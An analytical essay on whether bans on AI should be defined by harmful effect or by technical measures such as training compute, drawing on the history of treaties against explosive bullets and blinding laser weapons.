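# Defining prohibited AI by harmful effect or by technical capability

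## What a legal ban has to define

A law that bans a technology has to distinguish it from similar technologies. Lawmakers can name a harm and ban whatever causes it or is meant to cause it, as some well-known weapons treaties do. They can also name a technical property that an engineer can count or test, and apply the law to whatever has that property, as some recent rules on artificial intelligence (AI) do.

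The United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) forbids states to use lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, but it sets no limit on a laser's power. The European Union's AI Act includes a technical threshold. As Heim and Koessler (2024) explain in *Training Compute Thresholds*, the Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses "systemic risk", and puts extra duties on its developer, once training has taken more than 10^25 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 25 zeros). A regulator can apply this threshold by counting operations, but applying the protocol requires finding out what a laser's makers intended it to do.

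### Arms control and the law of war

In arms control, states agree to limit their own weapons. The defence analysts Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, define it to include any agreement on the research, development, production, fielding or use of a weapon. Such agreements apply at different stages. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty aims to keep the underlying technology from spreading. The bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions forbid states to make or stockpile the weapons but don't restrict the underlying technology, while the New START treaty between the United States and Russia only capped numbers. Lamberth and Scharre argue that legal form matters little to whether states comply. States comply mostly because they fear that a rival will answer a violation in kind, so each side wants some way of seeing what the other is doing.

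The law of war, or international humanitarian law, governs how the parties to an armed conflict may fight. Part of it protects civilians from indiscriminate attacks and weapons, and another part protects soldiers from weapons that cause suffering beyond any military need. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) lists the ban on blinding lasers in its casebook as a rule of this law. The protocol is also an arms control measure, because it forbids the use of such lasers and also forbids states to transfer them to anyone. Its definition therefore has to let a customs officer recognise a blinding laser in its crate, before it has harmed anyone.

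### How developers train a model, and what FLOP measures

An AI model of the kind these rules address is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, in a fixed arrangement called an architecture. Training starts from rough initial values. The training program feeds the model data, the model makes a prediction (of the next word in a text, for instance), and the program measures the error and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. Repeating this many times over a huge and varied body of data is called pre-training, and it gives the model its general abilities. Developers then improve the model in post-training by training it further on narrower material, using people's ratings of its answers, or teaching it to work with software tools. Once the model is in service, each user request runs a new calculation with the finished parameters, which is called inference.

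All of this is arithmetic, counted in FLOP. One FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two numbers that have decimal places. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model. A chip's speed is a different quantity, measured in FLOP per second; *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likens training compute to the distance a car has travelled. Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for AI, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that speed, a developer would need about 53,000 of these chips for a week, or about a thousand for a year, to reach the European threshold.

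A law that counts training compute must also define which computation to include. The European figure covers all computation used to improve a model before release, including fine-tuning (further training on narrower material) and the production of artificial training data. Heim and Koessler would count pre-training alone, because fine-tuning usually added only around one percent when they wrote, and because other companies later fine-tune models so often that a running total would be impractical. That argument looks weaker now. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements increasingly come from post-training and from letting models use more computing power while they produce answers. A count of training compute leaves out the computing power used to produce answers, however much it improves the model's abilities.

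### Four things a definition can refer to

A legal definition of prohibited AI can refer to the computing power used to train a model, its capability, its purpose or use, or its effect. If a model will one day help somebody make a biological weapon, the developer knows before training roughly how much computing power the run will take, because it has to budget for the chips. After training, testers can find out what the model is able to do by giving it a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with a score, or by red-teaming, in which people probe it for dangerous behaviour. Somebody later uses the model to help make the weapon, and the weapon then causes illness and deaths.

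Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, propose different uses for three measures along the path to harm. Training compute is easy to measure and can be forecast early, but it is furthest from the harm, so they would use it only as a first filter for models that need closer scrutiny. Capability is nearer, and they would use it to determine when a developer must add safeguards. Regulators ultimately want to limit risk, meaning the likelihood and severity of harm, but they argue that nobody can yet estimate it reliably for AI.

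Their third measure also shows that a definition by effect can cover likely harm before anyone is hurt. Under American aviation rules, for example, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Aviation engineers can calculate such probabilities from long records of failures, but there is much less evidence to go on for a model with new abilities.

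A technology's purpose can be set at different stages. The designers of a laser weapon decide its purpose when they design it, which is why a treaty can refer to it. The purpose of a general-purpose model is mostly decided by the user, and the same model may be used to draft a letter and to plan a fraud. A definition by purpose can therefore cover a weapon from the design stage, but it can usually cover a model only once someone uses it, unless the developer built the model for one task.

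Actual laws mix these elements. The laser protocol combines an effect with a purpose test by banning only lasers designed to cause permanent blindness. A laser that blinds someone by accident falls outside the ban. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, recommends a different mixture for AI. He suggests that lawmakers drop the term "artificial intelligence" from the scope of their rules, since it covers game-playing programs as well as systems that diagnose eye disease. They would instead name whatever causes the risk at issue, which might be a technical approach, an application such as facial recognition, or a capability such as acting physically on the world.

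### Misses, rules and proxies

Any of these definitions can be what Schuett calls over-inclusive, covering cases that don't need regulation given the law's purpose, or under-inclusive, leaving out cases that do. Nevada's first law on driverless cars, passed in 2011, was over-inclusive. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* recounts that it defined "autonomous vehicle" so broadly that it covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance, and the legislature had to repeal and replace it. The ban on poison gas adopted before the First World War was under-inclusive. Lamberth and Scharre point out that it covered only gas from projectiles, so Germany's release of chlorine from canisters at Ypres was technically allowed.

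Lawyers also distinguish bright-line rules from open standards. "Speed limit 55" is a bright-line rule, and "drive safely" is a standard that governs the same conduct. Drivers can obey the speed limit, and police can enforce it, without arguing over what counts as safe. But the rule forbids some safe driving and permits some dangerous driving. The standard fits its purpose more closely but leaves people unsure whether they have complied until a court rules. Schuett notes that the principle of legal certainty in the EU and the vagueness doctrine in the United States limit how much of this uncertainty a legislature may impose. Open standards can still survive these limits. American competition law, for example, grew out of a statute that simply declares combinations "in restraint of trade" illegal.

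Whether a ban names an effect or a technical property is a poor guide to whether it is a vague standard or a precise rule. "Permanent blindness" names an effect and is fairly exact. The AI Act's phrase "high impact capabilities" names a technical property but is not exact at all, although the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if it exceeds a compute threshold.

The speed limit is also a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for what the law is meant to control. Negotiators sometimes choose a proxy because they can't observe what they want to limit. Lamberth and Scharre write that several Cold War treaties limited whole classes of missile because a rule against nuclear-armed missiles alone would have been harder to check. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes training compute as a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and warns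 that such nested proxies easily stop serving their purpose. In *Why Context Not Compute Is the Key to AI Governance*, Frazier and Reddie (2025) reject compute as a proxy altogether because a small model in a sensitive setting can also do harm. They are right that compute misses such cases, but whether that counts against a compute threshold depends on the legal consequences of crossing it.

### Bans and triggers

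A ban makes an activity unlawful, while a trigger leaves it lawful but imposes duties such as reporting or testing. Both can be written as numerical thresholds. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of each from outside AI. American law bans the sale of children's products whose accessible parts contain more than 100 parts per million of lead. It also allows banks with more than $250 billion in assets to keep operating, but under closer supervision by the Federal Reserve.

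The best-known compute thresholds for AI trigger legal obligations. A company whose model exceeds the European threshold must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and keep the model secure. The American threshold of 10^26 operations, set in a 2023 executive order that President Trump later revoked, triggered reporting requirements. Neither threshold limited how large a model anyone could train. The EU's AI Act does ban some AI outright, but it defines those bans by what a system does to people, such as exploiting the vulnerabilities of elderly or disabled people.

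*The Role of Compute Thresholds* describes a 2024 American bill that would ban developers from training or releasing the largest models without a permit. The article also reports proposals for a ceiling on training compute above which nobody could build or release a model, with narrow exceptions such as an international safety consortium. Such a ceiling would be a true ban based on a technical property.

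A developer loses time and money when a compute threshold triggers tests on a harmless model, whereas a ban at the same threshold would stop the model altogether. Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds only as a first filter, and they add that a developer should be able to drop precautions that later prove unnecessary. Koessler and colleagues say that training compute should not define the conditions under which a risky activity may go ahead. Their case for compute as a trigger therefore gives little support to a compute ban.

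### Where the two camps part

The policy debate over AI is often about whether to regulate models or uses. Ball (2025), writing with a co-author for the Carnegie Endowment, reports the argument that regulating uses leaves developers free to experiment without licences and extensive technical standards. People who would define prohibited AI by its effects share much of that outlook, while those who prefer to define it by compute or capability want the law to cover the model itself. Much of their disagreement is about timing, technical change and checking.

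The definition of a banned system affects how early a regulator can act. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, while testers can measure capability only once there is a model to test. Harm can be observed only after it happens, so a regulator who wants to prevent it must rely on a forecast or on evidence of intent. Definitions based on compute or capability can be applied earlier, but they also cover models that would never have hurt anyone.

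A ban's definition should still work as technology changes. A definition based on an effect such as blindness does, because it applies whatever device causes the blindness. A limit on training operations is less stable. As training methods improve, the same number of operations produces a more capable model, and it also gets cheaper, so a threshold that was well placed at first can end up covering harmless models and missing dangerous ones. Capability tests avoid this problem, though developers can learn to tailor their models to the test.

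The definition also affects whether anyone can verify compliance. Lamberth and Scharre observe that a state could change the software in a weapon as soon as inspectors left, which makes a limit on what the software can do hard to police. Outsiders have some chance of tracking the chips that large-scale computing needs. Verification is also a problem within a single country. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI rule in New York as evidence that many companies may conclude that a law does not cover them if they alone decide whether it does.

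## Superfluous injury: a ban on an effect in general terms

By the 1860s several European armies had rifle bullets that exploded when they hit something hard. Soldiers fired them to blow up the enemy's artillery ammunition or to judge the distance to a target. In 1867 Russia modified its version so that it would also explode in a human body. This caught the attention of Tsar Alexander II, who proposed an international rule the following year (Trobec, *Old Laws, New Bullets*, 2026). His proposal led to the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, the first modern treaty on weapons. Today's rule protecting soldiers from needless suffering grew out of it.

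### A principle and a number

In the preamble to the *Declaration Renouncing the Use, in Time of War, of Explosive Projectiles*, the states agreed that the only legitimate aim of war is to weaken the enemy's forces, and that disabling soldiers is enough for that. Weapons that "uselessly aggravate the sufferings of disabled men, or render their death inevitable" go beyond this aim. In the binding part, which doesn't mention suffering, the parties agreed not to use, in wars among themselves, any projectile lighter than 400 grams that is explosive or carries inflammable material.

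The weight limit separated rifle ammunition from artillery shells. A shell can disable many soldiers at once, so its explosive charge has a military use. A rifle bullet normally hits one person, and an ordinary bullet would be enough to put that person out of the fight. Russia wanted only a partial ban, but the conference forbade all explosive bullets below the limit. Parks, an American military lawyer writing in *Small Arms Review* in 2006, explains that the delegates could not tell bullets that explode in flesh from bullets that explode only on a hard surface. They used weight and explosive content as a proxy for needless suffering. The proxy was too broad from the start because it also covered bullets meant to hit ammunition stores.

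Some delegations disliked regulating weapons that nobody had yet invented. The British argued that future developments were unknown and that rules would hold them back, and the Swedish delegation said that "one cannot prejudge the progress of science". Trobec notes that some historians trace the British position to the country's small army, which depended on better technology to make up for its size. The conference kept the binding rule narrow and added a clause reserving the parties' right to negotiate again "whenever a precise proposition shall be drawn up" about new weapons.

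### How the 400-gram line became obsolete

Aircraft and vehicles gave armies a reason to want small explosive projectiles again. In 1923 a conference at The Hague stated that explosive bullets fired by or against aircraft were not prohibited, even for states that had joined the Declaration. All armed forces used such ammunition in the Second World War. Since the Vietnam War, soldiers have also fired 40-millimetre grenades from hand-held launchers. On a plain reading, much of this breaks the Declaration, but Trobec reports that other states mostly did not protest. He quotes a textbook's view that the binding part has "no longer any practical importance".

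Lawyers have since restated the rule in terms of the harm, without reference to the projectile's weight. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, in the ICRC's study of customary law (rules that bind states because states follow them and accept them as law), describe it as a ban on the anti-personnel use of bullets "which explode within the human body". The British military manual likewise prohibits explosive weapons designed solely for use against people, but it permits explosive rounds for destroying equipment, even if they incidentally wound somebody.

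The restated rule fits its purpose better than the old one but is harder to apply, because it could mean bullets designed for use against people, bullets that a soldier intends to fire at people, or any bullet that explodes in somebody's body. Trobec agrees with the weapons lawyer William Boothby, who would look only at what a bullet was designed for, since that ties the rule to the reason an army acquired the weapon.

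### The dispute over the .50 calibre bullet

The choice between those readings mattered in a dispute over a Norwegian bullet. The Nordic Ammunition Company, based in Raufoss, had developed a .50 calibre (12.7-millimetre) round to use against helicopters and lightly armoured vehicles. It weighs about 43 grams, roughly a ninth of the old limit, and contains an explosive, an incendiary mixture and a tungsten core. The company designed it to pierce a metal skin and then burst into burning fragments inside.

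In 1998 the ICRC had the round fired into blocks of glycerine soap, which stand in for flesh, and concluded that the round violated the Declaration. Parks, who led the American delegation in the talks that followed, objected that flesh springs back after a bullet passes but soap keeps the hole at its widest, so an ordinary cavity can look like the mark of an explosion. The testers had also fired from 100 metres, although armies intended the round mainly for targets 500 to 1,500 metres away.

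Experts from the four countries that made the ammunition (Norway, Belgium, Switzerland and the United States) met the ICRC in Geneva in March 1999. Parks reports that they agreed that the 400-gram limit was obsolete and that a munition designed to detonate on hitting a human body would be illegal. The ICRC went further and held that a round was unlawful if there was any chance, under any circumstance, that even one would explode in a body.

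A second round of tests, in Switzerland that September, was less conclusive than Parks suggests. He writes that no projectile exploded in shots fired at reduced speed to simulate long range. But the official Swiss report raised the possibility of late deflagration (very fast burning, slower than detonation) in six of eighteen shots, and of early deflagration in two shots fired at full speed. In 2001 the ICRC took its case to the wider body of states in *Ensuring respect for the 1868 St. Petersburg Declaration*. Norway replied that December that the ammunition fully complied with international law, and no government disagreed. A Norwegian defence laboratory later attributed the suspicious traces to gas from the small incendiary charge in the nose.

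Parks is hardly a neutral witness, since he had carried out the American legal reviews that approved the Norwegian-made round. Still, the manufacturers' experts and the ICRC both accepted the principle and differed only over how to apply it. A reviewer can apply a design test by asking what the weapon is for. Under the ICRC's reading, someone has to fire the weapon into a test block, and the result depends on the range, the speed and the material of the block.

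### From a preamble to a binding rule

The principle in the preamble lasted better than the number. *The Principle of Superfluous Injury or Unnecessary Suffering* (Meyrowitz, 1994) follows it through a draft code from an 1874 conference in Brussels. That draft became the basis for the Hague Regulations of 1899, revised in 1907, which now bind all states as customary law. Article 23(e) of the 1907 English text forbids "arms, projectiles, or material calculated to cause unnecessary suffering". Article 35(2) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, forbids weapons and methods of warfare "of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering".

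"Calculated to cause" reads like a purpose test, whereas "of a nature to cause" depends on what the weapon does. The difference came from translating the French text of the Hague Regulations, the only authentic one, which describes weapons as "propres à causer des maux superflus", or apt to cause superfluous harm. The ICRC regards "calculated" as a plain error. English translators rendered "maux superflus" first as "superfluous injury" and then as "unnecessary suffering", and Additional Protocol I of 1977 uses both. The United States never joined the protocol, so American military lawyers continued to work from the 1907 wording.

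### Weighing injury against military need

No treaty defines superfluous injury. Lawyers decide whether a weapon causes it by weighing the injury against the military advantage. Explosive bullets illustrate this test. Ulysses Grant, whose Union troops faced them at Vicksburg in the American Civil War, wrote that the wounds were terrible and that a solid ball "would have hit as well". He called their use barbarous because it increased suffering "without corresponding advantage to those using them".

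Trobec puts the same reasoning in physical terms. An ordinary bullet wounds by transferring energy from the propellant. An explosive bullet adds the energy of the charge inside it. Either source of energy would be enough against one person, so using both is needless.

The result changes if the target is a lightly armoured vehicle. The projectile has to get through the armour and then do damage inside, and it may need the charge as well as the impact to do so. The crew might suffer the same wounds that Grant described, but those wounds would not be superfluous in law. The standard therefore forbids injury out of proportion to a military purpose, without setting a maximum level of injury, and there is no common unit for measuring injury against military purpose.

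Whether a weapon is lawful therefore depends largely on what the lawyer compares it with. In 1988 the US Army's chief lawyer approved a memorandum, drafted by Parks, on whether soldiers could lawfully use lasers to blind the enemy (reprinted in the ICRC's casebook as *United States, Memorandum of Law*). Parks reasoned that a weapon must be compared with others on the modern battlefield. Shell fragments, bullets and mines already blinded soldiers, and often killed them too, so he considered blinding by laser more humane and therefore lawful. He thought the rule did prohibit weapons designed or altered solely to increase suffering, for instance by making wounds harder to treat.

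That is a narrow reading. If the standard is whatever armies already use, it becomes more permissive as ordinary weapons become more destructive. States banned blinding lasers seven years later, but with a separate protocol.

### The duty to review new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges each party to examine a new weapon during its "study, development, acquisition or adoption". The party must determine whether using the weapon would "in some or all circumstances" break the Protocol or any other rule that binds it (Daoust 2001, *ICRC Expert Meeting on Legal Reviews of Weapons and the SIrUS Project*). Reviewers have to forecast the injury while the weapon is still being designed or tested.

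Article 36 does not tell states how to conduct a review, and no outside inspector checks the result. Compliance seems to have been low for a long time. Some 147 states had joined the Protocol by 1998, but in 2001 the ICRC knew of only a few countries with a review procedure. Daoust lists Australia, Germany, Norway, Sweden and the United States among them. The American procedure is based on Defense Department instructions that require military lawyers to examine a weapon during development and before purchase.

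The ICRC later published a guide to help governments set up such reviews. According to The Strategist's *Keeping up with conflict*, many countries say they are interested in assessing new weapons, but less is known about what they do in practice.

### The SIrUS project: an attempt to measure superfluous injury

A definition would make superfluous injury easier for a reviewer to forecast. In 1997 the SIrUS project, a group of experts working with the ICRC, proposed one based on medical records. The project's name comes from the initials of "superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering". Its editor, the surgeon Robin Coupland, set out the proposal in a journal article, *Towards a Determination of Which Weapons Cause "Superfluous Injury or Unnecessary Suffering"* (1998), and argued that lawyers should look at a weapon's effect before its technology. His example was the 1899 ban on expanding or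 "dum-dum" bullets. The ban describes how such bullets are built, so a manufacturer can comply with it and still make a permitted bullet that causes equally large wounds by flying faster.

The group drew on ICRC records of 26,636 war-wounded people admitted to hospital and on military medical publications. It tried to separate the effects of a weapon's design from the effects of its use, and counted only the effects of design. For example, a rifle's design determines how much energy each bullet can deliver, but a soldier who fires it into a crowd determines who gets hurt. The experts worked out what ordinary bullets, shells and grenades typically do to people, and drew up four criteria for effects outside that range. A weapon that met any one of them would cause superfluous injury.

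| Criterion | What ordinary weapons do | Weapons that meet it, according to Coupland |
|---|---|---|
| A specific disease, abnormal physical or mental state, permanent disability or disfigurement | Wounds that are not specific to one part of the body | Chemical and biological weapons, blinding lasers, anti-personnel mines |
| More than 25% of victims die in the field, or more than 5% in hospital | At most 22% die in the field; in hospital, 4.0% of those hit by fragments and 4.6% of those hit by bullets | Exploding bullets, anti-personnel mines, burning weapons |
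| Grade 3 wounds, the largest class in the Red Cross system | 8.3% of fragment wounds and 9.9% of bullet wounds | Exploding bullets, expanding bullets, anti-personnel mines |
| No well-recognised and proven treatment | Mostly treatable by established methods | Blinding lasers, possibly chemical and biological weapons |

Every weapon that states had already prohibited met at least one criterion, which Coupland counted in the scheme's favour. This is weaker support than it looks, because the experts knew which weapons were illegal when they chose the criteria. They also took the weapons that armies already used as their baseline, so an ordinary rifle was very unlikely to meet any of the criteria. The criteria measure how unusual an injury is, which does not show whether it serves a purpose.

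The numbers were also less firm than they appeared. The 4.6 percent hospital death rate for bullets comes from 124 deaths among 2,706 patients. The margin of error is about 0.8 percentage points, so the true rate for a legal bullet could be above the 5 percent limit. The rate also depends on the hospital, because a better surgeon lowers it without any change to the weapon. Critics also used the project's own data to attack the Red Cross wound classification.

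Military lawyers' deeper objection was that the criteria measured injury but left out military need. Coupland had already faced this problem with anti-tank weapons, which kill so many of the crews they hit that the mortality criterion seems to apply. He exempted them because armies need weapons powerful enough to destroy a tank, but this exception reintroduced the test that balances injury against military need.

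In 1999 the ICRC revised the proposal. A state would first establish whether a weapon's design caused any of the listed effects. If so, it would weigh the weapon's military utility against them and ask whether another lawful weapon could do the same job. In effect, the criteria would now trigger closer review rather than a ban. The revised proposal still did not win enough support. After discussing the project with twenty states, including the United States, Russia and China, in January 2001, the ICRC withdrew the criteria and concentrated on the review procedures. Doctors had been much more supportive than governments. The World Medical Association endorsed the project in 1998 but rescinded its endorsement ten years later, as the archived resolution of the WMA (1998) records.

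### Where states needed a specific treaty

States have mostly outlawed particular weapons by naming them. They banned expanding bullets in 1899, and chemical and biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol of 1925 and later conventions. *Blinding Laser Weapons* (Peters, 1996) describes the laser protocol as the first ban in more than a century on a specific weapon before it was widely deployed. States would have had less reason to negotiate these bans if the general standard had settled the cases.

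They have also declined to ban bullets by effect alone. In the 1899 debate on expanding bullets, the American delegate proposed to forbid "bullets which inflict uselessly cruel wounds", however they were made. Only Britain supported him. The conference instead prohibited bullets that expand or flatten easily in the body. A similar American proposal failed in 1907. The adopted wording left the gap for fast bullets that Coupland later complained about, but a soldier could check a cartridge against it.

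Anti-personnel mines are a harder case for the standard's defenders. They were among the worst weapons in wide use by Coupland's measures, since a buried mine typically tears off a foot or part of a leg. But states banned them in 1997 because of the danger to civilians, and the treaty does not find that mines cause soldiers unnecessary suffering. The general rules produced only a qualified answer on nuclear weapons. The ICRC notes that the International Court of Justice concluded in 1996 that their use would "generally" be contrary to the law of war.

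The general standard has still had some effect of its own. When armies no longer followed the 400-gram limit, the principle behind it became the basis for a narrower rule against bullets designed to explode in people, which even the governments that defended the Norwegian round accepted. Article 36 also gives a ministry's lawyers a reason to question a weapon that no treaty names. Their reviews may have stopped some designs before anyone outside the ministry heard of them, but governments disclose too little about the reviews to show how many.

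## Permanent blindness: a ban on one measured effect

By the late 1980s American companies were building lasers for the army that could permanently blind a soldier at long range. The army's lawyers held that the rule against superfluous injury allowed such weapons, but Sweden disagreed. States never settled the question. Instead, in October 1995 they added a protocol on blinding lasers to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that lets its parties add separate agreements on particular weapons.

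### From a rejected resolution to a draft treaty

A laser needs little power to blind someone, because the eye's lens focuses the beam on the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back. Peters explains that visible and near-infrared light (about 400 to 1,400 nanometres) passes easily through the front of the eye. Many military rangefinders, which measure the distance to a target by timing a reflected laser pulse, work within this range, at 1,064 nanometres. By the mid-1990s the Pentagon counted thirty countries using lasers for military purposes. A ban on every laser that could blind would therefore have prohibited equipment that armies already relied on to aim.

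Arkin, in *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*, dates Sweden's first proposal for a ban to 1973. In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference to note that using lasers to blind soldiers might already be illegal. According to Doswald-Beck's *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996), a few states that were interested in the weapons objected, and most of the others thought such weapons were science fiction. The conference settled for a general appeal to take care when developing new weapons. Sweden met the same indifference at the UN General Assembly.

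The ICRC then held four expert meetings between June 1989 and April 1991. Opponents of a new rule relied on the American army's argument that blinding was more humane than killing, so the third meeting compared blindness with other war injuries. According to Peters, conventional weapons such as rifles kill only about a quarter of the people they injure, and about half of wounded soldiers return to duty within fifty days. On those figures, many soldiers blinded by a laser would have recovered from an ordinary wound. The technical experts also doubted that anyone could build a laser weapon guaranteed only to dazzle. Doswald-Beck notes that a laser that blinds temporarily at one distance will blind permanently at a shorter one.

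The last meeting brought together 37 government officials from 22 countries. They disagreed about whether existing law already prohibited blinding by laser, but the great majority wanted a specific rule. In 1993, France asked for a conference to review the Convention. Governments wanted to use it to tighten the rules on landmines, and they left room for a new protocol only because Sweden kept pressing for one. Twenty-five countries had spoken in favour of a protocol on lasers by January 1995. Only the United States opposed it outright. Its delegate, Michael Matheson, said that the difficulties for legitimate military lasers would "outweigh any arguable humanitarian benefits to be gained".

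### The American reversal

That spring the Chinese company Norinco took a tripod-mounted "laser disturber", the ZM-87, to an arms fair. Norinco claimed in its sales leaflet that the device could "injure or dizzy" an enemy's eyes. The US Army was meanwhile preparing to buy the rifle-mounted Laser Countermeasure System (LCMS). Doswald-Beck thinks these two weapons helped the campaign for a ban, since many officials had assumed blinding lasers were far in the future. In May the campaign group Human Rights Watch published details of ten American programmes. On 31 July, 51 members of Congress wrote to the Secretary of Defense, William Perry, urging a change of policy.

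The Pentagon was still buying laser weapons when it changed its policy. On 31 August the army awarded a $16.8 million contract for fifty LCMS weapons and 25 low-power training sets. The next day the Pentagon prohibited the use of lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision" and said it supported a treaty. On 5 October, as negotiators in Vienna were finishing the text, Perry's deputy ordered the army to end the LCMS programme.

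The conference adopted the protocol on 13 October. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, records that the conference completed only this one of its two main tasks, because the landmine talks had failed.

### The wordings that states rejected

Sweden's text of August 1994 would have forbidden armies to use laser beams against people "with the intention or expected result of seriously damaging the eyesight of persons". The ICRC, which submitted its own text the same month, wanted to avoid any argument about what a soldier had intended or foreseen. Its first sentence read "Blinding as a method of warfare is prohibited" and didn't mention lasers, while its second barred the use of laser weapons against people's eyesight.

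The ICRC's first sentence came closer than anything else in the talks to banning an effect regardless of the device. Several governments said they could accept a ban on blinding people with lasers, but not a ban on blinding weapons of unspecified type.

In January 1995 the chairman of the preparatory talks proposed a compromise in three articles. The first would have forbidden armies to use laser beams "of a nature to cause permanent blindness" against people's eyesight as a method of warfare. The second would have forbidden the use of laser weapons "primarily designed to blind", with the word "permanently" in brackets because delegates had not agreed on it. The third would have exempted blinding as a side effect of legitimate use.

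Britain and the United States feared that the first article would expose their own soldiers to war crimes charges. A soldier who measured the distance to a tank with a laser might blind somebody inside it and then have to prove that this was an accident. The British delegation said it would have to restrict the normal use of lasers, which would make other weapons less accurate. Germany replied that the conference should worry about the victims of blinding rather than possible war criminals. It proposed to forbid only orders to blind, but China objected that a soldier could then blind enemies on his own initiative. The United States also called "method of warfare" ambiguous. Peters finds this unconvincing because a section of Additional Protocol I uses the term in its title.

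Most states would have accepted a ban on blinding as a method of warfare, but the conference decided by consensus. On the evening of 3 October, a few delegations met informally at Sweden's request and replaced the prohibition with a duty to take precautions. They presented the result to the other delegations as the only possible wording. Fifteen states said they would have preferred a stricter text.

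### What the four articles require

In the United Nations text, Article 1 prohibits the use of laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness "as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions". The ban applies only to weapons that meet its criteria for technology, purpose and effect. It doesn't cover chemicals that blind, or lasers designed to burn through metal or to dazzle.

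The phrase about combat functions settled a dispute over the word "specifically", which came from Perry's policy. The French delegation took "specifically designed" to mean exclusively designed, which would have made a laser intended for use against both eyes and sensors legal. The Americans said one blinding function was enough for a ban, and the ICRC persuaded them to write this into the article. Nobody proposed to describe the weapon by its power or wavelength. The ICRC thought a technical description would be extremely difficult to draft and would delay the protocol.

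The article protects only "unenhanced vision", meaning the naked eye or an eye with glasses or contact lenses. It bans use and transfer but not production. Ten states wanted it to ban production too, but four others argued that this would require verification measures, which there was no time to negotiate.

Article 2 requires states to take "all feasible precautions" against permanent blindness when they use any laser system. The only example it names is training, but some delegates also had eye-safe rangefinders in mind. Under Article 3, incidental blinding remains lawful when it results from the legitimate military use of lasers, "including laser systems used against optical equipment". Negotiators added that phrase in the informal talks on 3 October.

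The addition caused trouble because binoculars are optical equipment. A laser aimed at them passes through the lenses and blinds the person behind them, usually without harming the binoculars. Doswald-Beck argues that nobody could call this blinding "incidental", which seems the right reading of Article 3. But Article 1 covers only unenhanced vision, which a person looking through binoculars does not have. Read literally, the protocol would not ban a weapon designed only to blind people who are using binoculars.

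Article 4 defines permanent blindness as irreversible and uncorrectable loss of vision that is seriously disabling. It equates serious disability with visual acuity below 20/200 on the Snellen eye-chart scale, measured with both eyes. A person at that limit sees at 20 feet what someone with normal sight sees at 200 feet. The United States had proposed 20/400, which would have excluded less severe injuries.

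John Marshall, an expert on laser injuries whom the ICRC brought to Vienna, advised against using either figure. Visual acuity measures how blurred sight is, which is useful for cataracts, but a laser destroys patches of the retina. The scale also ignores the field of vision, so someone could lose much of their side vision and still read the chart. And because the test uses both eyes, a soldier blinded in one eye might pass it. Marshall and a UN specialist recommended describing the disability in words. The delegates kept both a description and a number, since some wanted a figure for judging whether a state had violated the protocol. One delegation said its weapons designers needed the figure too.

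The numerical threshold for blindness matters less than it seems to, because Article 1 depends on what designers intended, so a lawyer can apply it without testing a victim's eyesight. A company would also struggle to design a weapon that causes slightly milder injuries, because the damage depends on the distance and on where the beam strikes the retina, which designers can't control.

### Three lasers of similar power

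Suppose an army owns three lasers, each able to blind a person permanently at 100 metres. The first is a rangefinder. The second is a dazzler, intended to overwhelm a person's vision briefly at 500 metres. The third is a weapon designed to destroy eyesight.

| Wording | Rangefinder, used to measure distance | Dazzler, aimed at people's eyes | Anti-eye laser, aimed at people's eyes |
|---|---|---|---|
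| Sweden, August 1994 | Lawful | Lawful at 500 metres, unlawful where the user expects serious damage | Unlawful |
| ICRC, August 1994 | Lawful | Apparently unlawful at any distance | Unlawful |
| Chairman's draft, January 1995 | Lawful | Doubtful, because the beam can blind permanently | Unlawful |
| Protocol as adopted | Lawful, with precautions | Lawful, with precautions | Unlawful to use or transfer |

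A limit on power would have treated all three devices alike. Every wording in the table allows the rangefinder and forbids the use of the anti-eye laser, so the choice of wording mainly affects the dazzler.

The rejected texts and the adopted protocol also differ on misuse. All three rejected texts would have forbidden a soldier to deliberately shine the rangefinder into an enemy's eyes at 100 metres. Article 1 of the adopted protocol does not, because the rangefinder was not designed to blind. Doswald-Beck and Peters both infer from the duty of precaution in Article 2 that a commander still may not order this. Mexico, Ecuador and Iran declared at the conference that they understood the protocol to forbid deliberate blinding. An American army memorandum of November 1995 suggested that states had meant to outlaw only mass blinding, not the blinding of an individual soldier. Perry rejected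 that distinction the following May. The negotiators could have avoided the argument by keeping a rule against the act of blinding.

### The record since 1995

The protocol came into force on 30 July 1998, six months after Hungary became the twentieth state to ratify it. By March 2025 it had 111 parties, according to the UN disarmament office's (UNODA) list, *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*. China joined in 1998, Russia in 1999 and the United States in 2009, as recorded in *Additional Protocol to the Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use* on Overheid.nl, the Dutch government's treaty database. Iran, North Korea and Syria are not parties to the Convention itself. Many parties have declared that they will also observe the protocol in peacetime where its provisions can apply.

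The two weapons that had alarmed negotiators did not spread as feared. The United States cancelled the LCMS, and Doswald-Beck saw signs in 1996 that Norinco had withdrawn its laser from the market. The American army had sent prototypes of two other systems, Stingray and Dazer, to the 1991 Gulf War, but Human Rights Watch reports that the army did not use them.

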